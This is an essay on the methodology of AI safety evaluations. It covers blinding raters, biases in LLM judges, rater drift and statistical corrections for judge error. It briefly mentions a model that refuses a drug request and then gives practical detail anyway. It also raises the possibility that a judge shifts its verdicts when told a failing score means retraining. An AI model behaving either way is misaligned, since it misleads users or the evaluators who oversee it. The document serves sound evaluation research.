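Later syntheses give more weight to one side or the other, but they partly reuse the same evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes, but found little bias when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled. Its figure for subjective outcomes comes from a single study and is identical to the 2012 review's, so it doesn't independently confirm that review.

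Pitre and colleagues rated most of the evidence as low certainty, mainly because comparisons between trials are open to confounding. They rated the within-trial comparisons as moderate certainty. Their ratings were for whether the bias was large enough to matter, with the threshold set at 10%, and they say the ratings would have been higher if they had only asked whether the bias existed. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 and called this high-certainty evidence in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*.

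The within-trial evidence seems the better guide for safety tests, because safety ratings are subjective and raters often have a stake in the result. Evaluators also don't need to settle the medical dispute, because they can test for the effect themselves. The paired design is expensive to run on patients, but an AI evaluator can have two groups rate the same stored responses and show the model's name to only one group.

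### Keeping human raters blind

Many medical trials don't use blinded assessors or don't report whether they did. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at 125 trials from four leading journals. In each trial, some of the people involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 26% of the trials reported blinded assessment, and 51% didn't report whether assessors were blinded. Independent assessors were blinded in 71% of the trials that used them, compared with 24% of the trials where doctors or carers assessed the outcome. Similarly, an AI company's own safety team will often know which model is about to be released, while hired raters needn't know.

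A statement that raters were blinded is more useful if it explains how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials. All 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported that the assessors were blinded, but five didn't explain how. A therapy patient can easily mention the therapist to an assessor. Likewise, a model's response can include its name or its developer's, and a file path in an agent's log may contain the name. These names are simple to remove, but a rater who uses the models every day may still recognise one by how it uses headings or refuses requests.

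Evaluators can check whether raters recognize the models by asking them to guess which one wrote each response. If raters guess after rating a response, their guess may depend on the rating. A rater who believes that model B is dangerous will guess B whenever a response looks harmful, and will often be right if B is more harmful. It is better to use responses to harmless requests, where raters can identify the model only by its style.

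When a person or an auditor model runs the conversation, that tester also needs to be blinded to which model it is. A tester who expects a model to be unsafe may push it harder and so get more harmful responses. Blinding the raters doesn't prevent this, because they would be scoring those responses accurately. In medicine this is called performance bias.

### Style is still visible to an LLM judge

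An evaluator can easily hide a model's name from an LLM judge, because the judge sees only what the evaluator puts in its prompt. But the prompt has to include the response as written, and judges react to wording that has nothing to do with safety.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. In the first test, a judge compared a response with a copy that had one superficial change, and either chose the safer one or called it a tie. One such change was adding an apology at the start. For example, one response contained ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The changed copy began by apologizing and saying that a chatbot couldn't respond, then gave the same tweets. The right answer was a tie because the harmful content was the same.

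The second test was closer to normal use. Judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate (the share of comparisons it won) changed when all its responses began with an apology. These are the results for seven of the judges, in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning that the judge disliked the apology:

| Judge | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Change in the model's win rate |
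|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The figures in the middle column are large partly because the two texts were otherwise identical, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. The last column better shows how much these preferences would distort a real evaluation. If one model habitually apologised before complying, the win rates GPT-4 Turbo and Command R gave it would differ by an extra 23 points, even if the model's name were hidden from both.

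Real models do something similar. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused a drug request but then gave practical detail. A judge that gives too much credit for the refusal would make such a model look safer than it is.

The other changes usually mattered less. Making a response longer without changing its meaning moved win rates by at most about two points, and adding a fake source lowered them by up to eight points. The order of the two responses moved win rates by up to 29 points, but an evaluator can largely cancel this effect by running every comparison in both orders.

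Judges that agreed with human labels weren't reliably the robust ones. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the human labels by looking for apologies. Combining judges helped more, especially in a panel of three that included judges with opposite biases, although apologies and the order of the responses still had some effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose that panel using results from the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new responses.

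All 11 judges are from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, so the numbers in the table don't apply to current judges. The larger judges weren't consistently more robust than the smaller ones, so better models may still have the problem. The first test needs no human labels, so evaluators can easily repeat it on the judge they plan to use.

Style can affect the harmful-response rates that most safety tests report, as well as win rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that the share of harmful responses a judge missed changed by up to 0.24 when the style of the responses changed. If two models were both harmful 10% of the time, but the judge's miss rate differed by 0.24 because of their styles, the judge would report a false gap of 2.4 percentage points.

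### Judges that rate their own family

A judge may also favour responses from its own model family, which researchers call self-preference or self-enhancement bias. Hiding the model's name may not help, because the judge could recognise its own style or prefer it without recognising it. In safety evaluations, a model that answered a request because it considered the request harmless will probably also consider the answer harmless when it acts as the judge. The model is then applying the same standard twice, which has little to do with favouritism, but either effect makes the measured harm rate too low.

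Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates itself highly may be right. In data from Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash gave better answers. GPT-5.2 might have favoured itself, Claude might have favoured Gemini, or both might have happened. Telling these explanations apart requires human labels or several judges from model families that aren't being rated.

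The simplest precaution is to use judges from outside the model families being tested. This matters less when comparing one model before and after a change, because most of the favouritism should cancel out.

### Testing the effect of a name

The effect of blinding is easier to measure cleanly with an LLM judge than with human assessors. In a medical trial, an assessor who has seen which treatment a patient received can't forget it, so the blinded and unblinded assessments need different people. An LLM judge normally keeps no memory between calls, so the same judge can score a response with the correct model name, with another model's name and with no name. Any consistent difference between the scores comes from the label. In a before-and-after comparison, a label such as "new version" is worth testing the same way, because it may suggest that the model has improved.

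Each condition needs repeated calls to the judge, since its verdict can change even when the input doesn't. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated identical comparisons at temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no judge's win rates moved by more than one point. If a model's name had shifted win rates by three or four points, the shift would therefore have been easy to detect with those judges.

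The same experiment can test whether the stated consequences of a verdict affect the ratings. A prompt might include a statement that a failing score will delay a model's release or lead to its retraining. A judge that takes this into account is no longer rating only the response, and if the prompt mentions a consequence for just one of the models, the effect becomes part of the measured gap between them. The evaluator can run the same responses with and without the statement, or simply leave it out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't test names or consequences, so their results don't indicate how large these effects would be.

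Human raters at an AI company may know the consequences without being told. The medical reviews tested whether assessors who were more involved in the trial were more biased. They found no clear relationship, but they included only 21 and 16 trials and could easily have missed one.

### What blinding can't remove

Blinding prevents a model's name from shaping raters' expectations, as long as nothing else reveals which model it is. It doesn't change how strict raters are or what they consider safe. The three psychiatrists were blinded and still disagreed widely about disclaimers. If one model includes more disclaimers, a blinded rater who cares about them will still prefer that model, and may be right to do so.

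Evaluators could also hide style by having another model rewrite every response in the same neutral voice. This would remove some cues, but it could also change how harmful a response is. The rewriter might drop a warning, tidy up vague instructions until they work, or refuse to reproduce the worst responses. It might also write in a style that one of the judges prefers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant acknowledge this problem in their own study, which used Command R both to lengthen responses and as a judge. It is safer to add the same apology to both models' responses and check whether the gap between their ratings changes, because this leaves the original content intact.

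Hiding too much information from raters can make their ratings less accurate. For example, raters need to see an agent's instructions to tell whether it was allowed to delete a file, but those instructions may reveal which company's product it is. In that case, the evaluator can replace the company's name with an invented one and leave the permissions unchanged.

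## What happens to a trend when the raters change?

Suppose a company tests its model every quarter, and the model's true harmful-response rate stays at 5%. The published rate can still change. If the rater sometimes labels the same response differently on a second reading, the published rate will fluctuate, perhaps between 4.6% and 5.4%. If the rater gradually gets stricter, the rate may creep up to 8%. And if the company switches to a stricter rater, the rate will jump in the quarter of the switch.

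The wobble is random error, which shrinks as the company tests more responses. The creep in a rater's standard and the jump when the company changes raters are both rater drift, and testing more responses only makes the false trend look more certain. The jump is easier to deal with because the company knows when it changed raters and can compare the old rater with the new one, while it has no such record of the creep.

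### Drift in exam marking

Exam boards have worried about this for decades, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on the day it was given. Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen published one of the best-known studies in 2000. Over seven days, 16 raters marked writing by about 8,300 primary school pupils, and at the end they marked the first day's scripts again. Two randomly chosen raters marked each script, according to a tutorial in ACER's *The Analysis of Rater Effects* that uses data from the same project. Ten of the 16 raters were significantly more or less severe at the end than at the start. Each rater marked about 1,000 scripts, so fairly small shifts could be statistically significant, and the result is better evidence that drift was common than that it was large.

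An exam board can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it from that rater's scores. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested how long such a correction stays useful. They used generalizability theory to estimate how much rater error the correction removed from four components of a clinical skills exam for US medical licensing. Severity estimates could lose much of their value over the following months, and applying them sometimes became counterproductive.

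Simple algebra shows how a correction can do harm. Suppose the raters' severities have variance $\sigma^2$ both when the board estimates them and when it applies the correction, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two. Without a correction, severity contributes $\sigma^2$ to the error. Subtracting the old estimates leaves

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The correction removes 80% of the severity error if $\rho$ is 0.9, leaves it unchanged if $\rho$ is 0.5, and makes it 40% larger if $\rho$ is 0.3.

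Raters can also change in ways that a severity estimate misses. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which US high school students take for college credit. Some raters became more or less accurate as the marking progressed, while others changed how they used the categories of the scale. A rater who starts avoiding the top and bottom scores may keep the same average, but the gap between the scores of good and bad essays will shrink. The same change in a safety test would shrink the gap between two models' scores.

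The size of the change in scores varies a lot between studies. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* examined clinical exams in which examiners watch one medical student after another. The researchers placed identical video performances early or late in the sequence. Examiners scored the same videos 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late, a Cohen's d of 0.35. The live students' scores showed no significant trend, so the change in the examiners was detectable only with a fixed performance.

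At the other extreme, Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes drift across yearly rounds of a school testing programme. The total effect of the drift was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Mathematics scoring stayed about the same, and short English answers were marked slightly more strictly. Essay marking became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others, so some of the drift probably cancelled out. The company scores tests commercially, and its own staff did the study.

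Averaging over a large pool of raters can limit drift even when individuals are erratic. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' severity and consistency weren't stable from one exam to the next. If 16 raters drift independently, their average drifts only about a quarter as far as a typical individual, but a safety test with a single LLM judge doesn't get this reduction because it has no other raters to average over.

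### An improvement that the raw scores hid

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) follows an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for micro1, a recruitment firm. The study measured the agent's reliability rather than its safety, but a safety team that tracks a model over several months has the same problem.

The firm's reviewers watched 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure, and the researchers averaged the scores into an index measured in standard deviations. Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings from one batch.

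B was much stricter than A. On recordings from the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. A recording's batch explained only 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

The monthly trends therefore depend on how the analysis treats the reviewers:

| Change per month | Raw scores | Adjusted for reviewer | Reviewer A only |
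|---|---|---|---|
| Index (standard deviations) | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Critical failures (percentage points) | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

Judging by the raw index, the agent hadn't improved at all in five months. The arithmetic behind this is simple. The average score in batch $t$ is

$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}$$

where $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability, $\gamma_r$ is how far reviewer $r$'s scores sit above or below A's, and $s_{rt}$ is the share of the batch that reviewer $r$ scored. On 9 May, A scored everything, so the middle term was zero. In the 10 August batch, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, and 0.43 × −0.79 is −0.34. The adjusted index rose by 0.48 between those dates, the change of reviewers took away 0.34, and the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

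The same change of reviewers had the opposite effect on critical failures, such as a session dropping out. B was stricter than A about how long a pause could last, but within a batch B flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often on average. As B took over more of the work, the raw failure rate therefore fell faster than it would have if the mix of reviewers had stayed the same. A firm that assumed B was stricter on everything and corrected for it would have made this error worse.

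Zhang and Esposito therefore estimated a separate severity for each aspect. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed on whether the video froze. They seem to have disagreed mostly about degree. A change of raters will probably affect safety scores more when raters judge how dangerous a response is than when they judge whether it names a dose.

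Even the separate correction for critical failures is rough. B's failure rate was 7.2 points below A's in the 21 May batch, but from mid-July the two rates were within about half a point, presumably because there were fewer failures to disagree about. A constant correction of 2.2 points is therefore too small for the May batch and too large for the later ones. In August it raises the failure rate by nearly a full point more than B's scoring had lowered it, which may be why A's scores alone show a faster fall than the adjusted ones. Neither estimate of the fall is precise enough to rule out no change.

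### What overlapping reviewers can and can't reveal

If B had replaced A on 21 May instead of joining A, the scores would have dropped sharply, and the firm couldn't have known whether the reviewer was stricter or the agent was worse. Because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, they were judging the same agent at the same time, so any consistent difference between their scores has to come from the reviewers. The firm can use that difference to convert all of B's scores to A's scale. If B had later overlapped with a new reviewer, D, after A had left, the firm could also have converted D's scores to A's scale through B, though each overlap adds its own sampling error.

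The method works only if recordings are assigned without regard to difficulty and each reviewer's severity stays constant. The first condition matters because A and B scored different recordings, so if B got more with bad internet connections, B would look stricter. Zhang and Esposito checked the second condition in the nine batches that both reviewers scored. The gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would easily produce. In the 10 August batch it was 0.68. Using that figure instead of the overall 0.79 would reduce the rise since 9 May from 0.48 to about 0.43, which doesn't change the conclusion.

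The check can show that A and B drifted apart, but not that they drifted together. If both reviewers' standards move by the same amount $c_t$, then

$$\theta_t + \gamma_r = (\theta_t - c_t) + (\gamma_r + c_t)$$

and both sides predict exactly the same scores. Had A and B both become more lenient by a tenth of a standard deviation per month, the adjusted trend would look just as it does, but the agent wouldn't have improved. Before 21 May there isn't even a second reviewer, so that part of the trend rests on A alone.

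Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that the reviewers' shared standard didn't change. The largest jump in their adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the 21 May and 1 June batches, just after B joined and seven weeks after the last update to the agent. They suggest that the update took time to have an effect, that an unrecorded change reached the agent, or that the applicants changed. The scores would fit equally well if the reviewers had changed their standards together, for example after discussing how to apply the rubric.

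Shared drift is unlikely to explain the whole trend. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and the people filing them had never seen the rubric. Engineers had also been working on conversation structure, and the share of interviews that lost points for it fell from 63% to 23%. Neither fact is much help in estimating the size of the improvement. Complaints also depend on who the applicants are, and by the summer more applicants were coming through search and advertising.

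### Asking the same judge twice

An LLM judge can contradict itself when it rates the same item more than once. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary contradicted its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where they chose between two chatbots' answers, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

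The overall results varied far less than the individual verdicts. On the summaries, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.32 percentage points for Qwen, 0.50 for DeepSeek and 2.06 for Llama.

Much of the inconsistency comes from temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 responses five times at each temperature. The typical spread of its scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Its average scores still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy at every temperature, but this was a fairly easy test because the responses came from three widely separated levels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of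 the time at temperature 1.

An evaluator can therefore remove most of the variation by setting the temperature to 0. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points in Haldar and Hockenmaier's data, no more than a judge ordinarily varies from one run to the next, though they argue that it hurts accuracy. They make a stronger case for taking a majority vote over three runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

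*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute, doesn't set a temperature for its judge, so the model provider's default of 1.0 applies. Over 20 identical runs, the judge's verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba forced the judge to pick its most likely next word every time. Newer Claude models (Opus 4.7 and 4.8) no longer accept a temperature setting.

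How much this matters depends on how many responses the test includes. If 50 of 1,000 responses are coin flips for the judge and the rest are clear, the harmful-response rate has a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points between runs. If seven of 50 are coin flips, the standard deviation is 2.6 points, which is enough to change a pass into a fail when a release depends on a threshold.

Changing a judge's temperature can also shift its average. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of flagging each of 100 ambiguous responses. At temperature 1 it will flag about 20 of them. At temperature 0 it will always choose the more likely verdict and flag none. If a provider changes the default temperature between two quarterly tests, the evaluator may mistake the result for a change in the model being tested. Sunkavalli found little sign of this in essay marking, where each of the 11 judges' average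 scores at temperatures 0 and 0.7 differed by no more than nine points on a 1,000-point scale. But random errors on a long scale can go up or down, while a judge that calls nearly everything safe can err in only one direction.

### A new version is a new rater

Replacing a judge with its successor can move scores much further. Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered a plan to compare five pairs of older and newer judges on the same 977 Brazilian practice essays. The changes in average score, out of 1,000, were:

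| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. An evaluator could not have predicted the next change from the earlier ones, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much stricter. A school that marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points, or 0.74 of the standard deviation of human scores, even if the students wrote equally well in both years. The judges all ran on one hosting platform, so some of these shifts may come from the platform's software rather than the models.

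Agreement with human scores, measured with a version of kappa for ordered scales, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had predicted instead that the shifts would be silent, with severity changing while agreement stayed the same. An evaluator who tracks agreement might therefore notice that something has changed, but wouldn't learn whether the judge had become stricter or by how much.

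### Pinning the judge, or rescoring old outputs

The obvious remedy is to pin the judge by using one dated version for every test. This keeps planned upgrades out of the trend, but it works only until the provider withdraws that version. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform reclassified Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it had marked the English ones. Zhang and Esposito also point out that a vendor can update the model it serves under the same name. An evaluator can avoid both problems by downloading an open-weight judge and running it with unchanged software.

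A judge that never changes can still produce a false trend, because the models it rates change. Suppose a judge from 2024 underrates the harm in responses that contain an apology, and each new model apologises more often before complying with a harmful request. The measured harm rate will fall even though the models are no safer.

The alternative is to keep every old response and have the new judge rescore them all. This is cheap with an LLM judge: Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, or less than half a cent each. Because one judge scores the whole series, its severity cancels out of the differences between years, but any tendency to treat particular models differently remains.

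If rescoring everything is impractical, rescoring a fixed sample can at least detect the change. In Sunkavalli's data, having both versions mark the same 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays. Detecting a change in harmful-response rates takes far more responses, because a yes-or-no label contains less information than a score out of 1,000. If the new judge alone flags 3% of responses and the old judge alone flags 1%, an evaluator would need about 780 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the two-percentage-point rise.

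*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the way a testing company selects old responses for rescoring can by itself make unchanged raters look stricter, more lenient or stable. For example, a judge might apply the same standard on two occasions and flag 50 of 1,000 responses each time, with only 20 flagged both times. If the evaluator rescores the 50 responses flagged the first time and 50 of the others, to get a balanced sample, the judge will flag about 20 of the first group and one or two of the second. The flagged share of the sample drops from 50% to about 22%, so the judge looks far more lenient. The evaluator can avoid this by rescoring a random sample, or by weighting each group by its share of the original 1,000, which brings the rate back to 5%.

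Rescoring old recordings is slower with people, but it can expose shared drift that overlapping reviewers can't, because the recordings stay the same while the reviewers change. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used a rescore of the first year's test to adjust for changes in the raters on a statewide school test. It found that rater severity had affected both the writing and the reading scores. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, tested a related approach that uses benchmark essays to connect readers who otherwise mark different scripts.

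The interview firm could do the same by mixing some March recordings into a later batch without telling reviewer A which ones they are. If two scores that A gives the same recording usually differ by about one standard deviation, about 30 recordings would be enough to detect a drift of half a standard deviation, which is roughly the size of the whole improvement.

Stored outputs are less useful when an auditor model ran the conversations and has since been replaced. Rescoring last year's transcripts with a new judge doesn't show what last year's model would have done with this year's auditor. The evaluator has to run the old model again to find out, which is possible only if its developer still offers it.

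## Can rater error be corrected after the ratings are in?

An evaluator can correct a finished set of ratings, but only with extra information about the raters. Human labels for a sample of responses show how often a judge is wrong. Without labels to treat as the truth, responses scored by several raters can still show how strict each rater is compared with the others.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

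Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They took the formula for the measured rate and solved it for the true one:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, measured rates of 17% and 24% become 10% and 20%, so the correction also restores the ten-point gap. If the specificity is really 0.92, the corrected rates are 12.5% and 22.2%. Both rates are more than two points higher, but the gap is still 9.7 points because the same error in specificity affects both models.

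The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Evaluators have to estimate it from human labels, and Lee and colleagues show how the uncertainty in those labels enters the result. If the judge flags a share $p$ of $n$ responses, the corrected rate is $\theta$, and people have labelled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful responses, the variance is approximately

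$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

Suppose the judge flags 17% of 1,000 responses. People label another 200 random responses from the same model and find 180 harmless and 20 harmful. The corrected rate is 10%, plus or minus 7.0 points. An evaluator who treated the judge's error rates as known, rather than estimated from those 200 labels, would report plus or minus 3.3 points. Unlimited judge labels would narrow the correct interval only to plus or minus 6.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

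The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 10%, with an interval of only 4.2 points either way, so adding the judge has made the result less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected result is more precise than the human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judge labels. With a judge below about 85% accuracy, it is never more precise. For a harmful-response rate of 2%, by their formula, the judge must be about 98% accurate on both kinds of response to improve on the human labels.

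None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For rare harms, the Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most attractive when an evaluator can reuse one set of human labels for many models, which requires the judge to make the same errors on all of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

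*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general way to combine a few real measurements with many machine predictions. To estimate a harmful-response rate, the evaluator takes the judge's average and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label in the labelled sample.

In the same example, the judge flags 34 of the 200 labelled responses, made up of 16 of the 20 harmful ones and 18 of the 180 harmless ones. The average difference is (20 − 34)/200, or −7 points, so the judge's 17% becomes 10%. This correction works whatever kind of errors the judge makes, provided the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being tested.

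The interval is 5.1 points either way, which is still wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on unlabelled responses} - \text{judge's average on labelled responses})$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.37. All the results for the example are:

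| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 17% | ± 2.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | ± 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ± 5.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 10% | ± 4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 10% | ± 3.6 points |

The judge alone has the narrowest interval, and it's the only one that misses the true rate.

The share of human labels that PPI++ can save depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Even with unlimited judge labels, the saving can't exceed the square of that correlation. In *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model or defence had produced them. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses they labelled unsafe and 43 of the 314 they labelled safe. The correlation is 0.82, so a judge like this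 could save up to 68% of the human labels on a similar set of responses. If only 5% of the responses were unsafe, a judge with the same error rates could save at most 23%.

A poor judge may add no precision to the human labels used to correct it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But 10% was only 41 to 49 labels, and an ordinary 90% interval from that many human labels alone is at most 26 points wide. The judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision.

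### Certifying that a model is safe enough

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these ideas to test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Its own method converts that limit into a limit on how often the judge flags failures, then lowers the second limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 5%, and the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.8 and 0.9, each based on 100 human labels. The judge would flag 13.5% of responses from a model that fails exactly 5% of the time. With 10,000 judge labels and a 5% risk of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the allowance for sampling error is 4.7 points, so a model passes only if the judge flags less than 8.8% of its responses. If the estimated error rates are right, the judge would flag 10% of a perfectly safe model's responses, and the model would fail.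 The same model would easily pass a test based on 200 human labels of its own responses.

Feng and colleagues tried their method on toxicity classifiers and on Alpaca-7B's responses to prompts from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. With a good judge, it passed acceptable models more often than a test using only the human labels. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still, though none matched a test given the judge's exact error rates. The method's approximations also become less accurate when failures are rare, which is when an evaluator is most likely to want a certificate.

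### When a correction makes a comparison worse

An evaluator might want to save labels by calibrating the judge on an old model and applying the correction to a new one. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can fail here even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the old model was harmful 30% of the time. The judge would have flagged 31%, so the average correction is −1 point. If the new model is harmful 10% of the time, the judge flags 17%, and the corrected estimate is 16%.

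Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%, because it depends only on the error rates. But those can also change from one model to another. In the earlier example, two models were both harmful 10% of the time, but a judge with a lower specificity for model B reported 12.5% for A and 21.5% for B. Correcting both models with A's error rates gives 10% and 22%, which increases the false gap from nine points to 12. Removing the gap requires correcting B with its own error rates.

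When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the correction divides the measured gap by J. This restores a real gap that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges any false gap by the same factor.

A small mismatch between the judge's error rates on two models can make the corrected gap less accurate than the raw one. Suppose the true rates are 10% for A and 20% for B, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.900 for A and 0.884 for B. The raw gap is then 8.3 points, which is 1.7 too small, and the gap corrected with A's error rates is 11.8 points, which is 1.8 too large. An evaluator would need labels for about 5,900 harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in specificity. If the specificity had been slightly higher for B than for A, the correction would have helped.

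Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. The answer key provided the truth. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the methods gave these gaps:

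| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Gemma wrongly scored below Qwen. Correcting both models with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers meant dividing the gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made Qwen's false lead 2.6 times as large. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead. It did so by a similar amount with a second judge, which suggests that the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma.

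Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates. On biology, this check would have given a clear warning. On mathematics, the difference in J wasn't statistically significant, but the shared correction still turned a true gap of 0.3 points into −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that sharing error rates is safe, especially when the two models are close.

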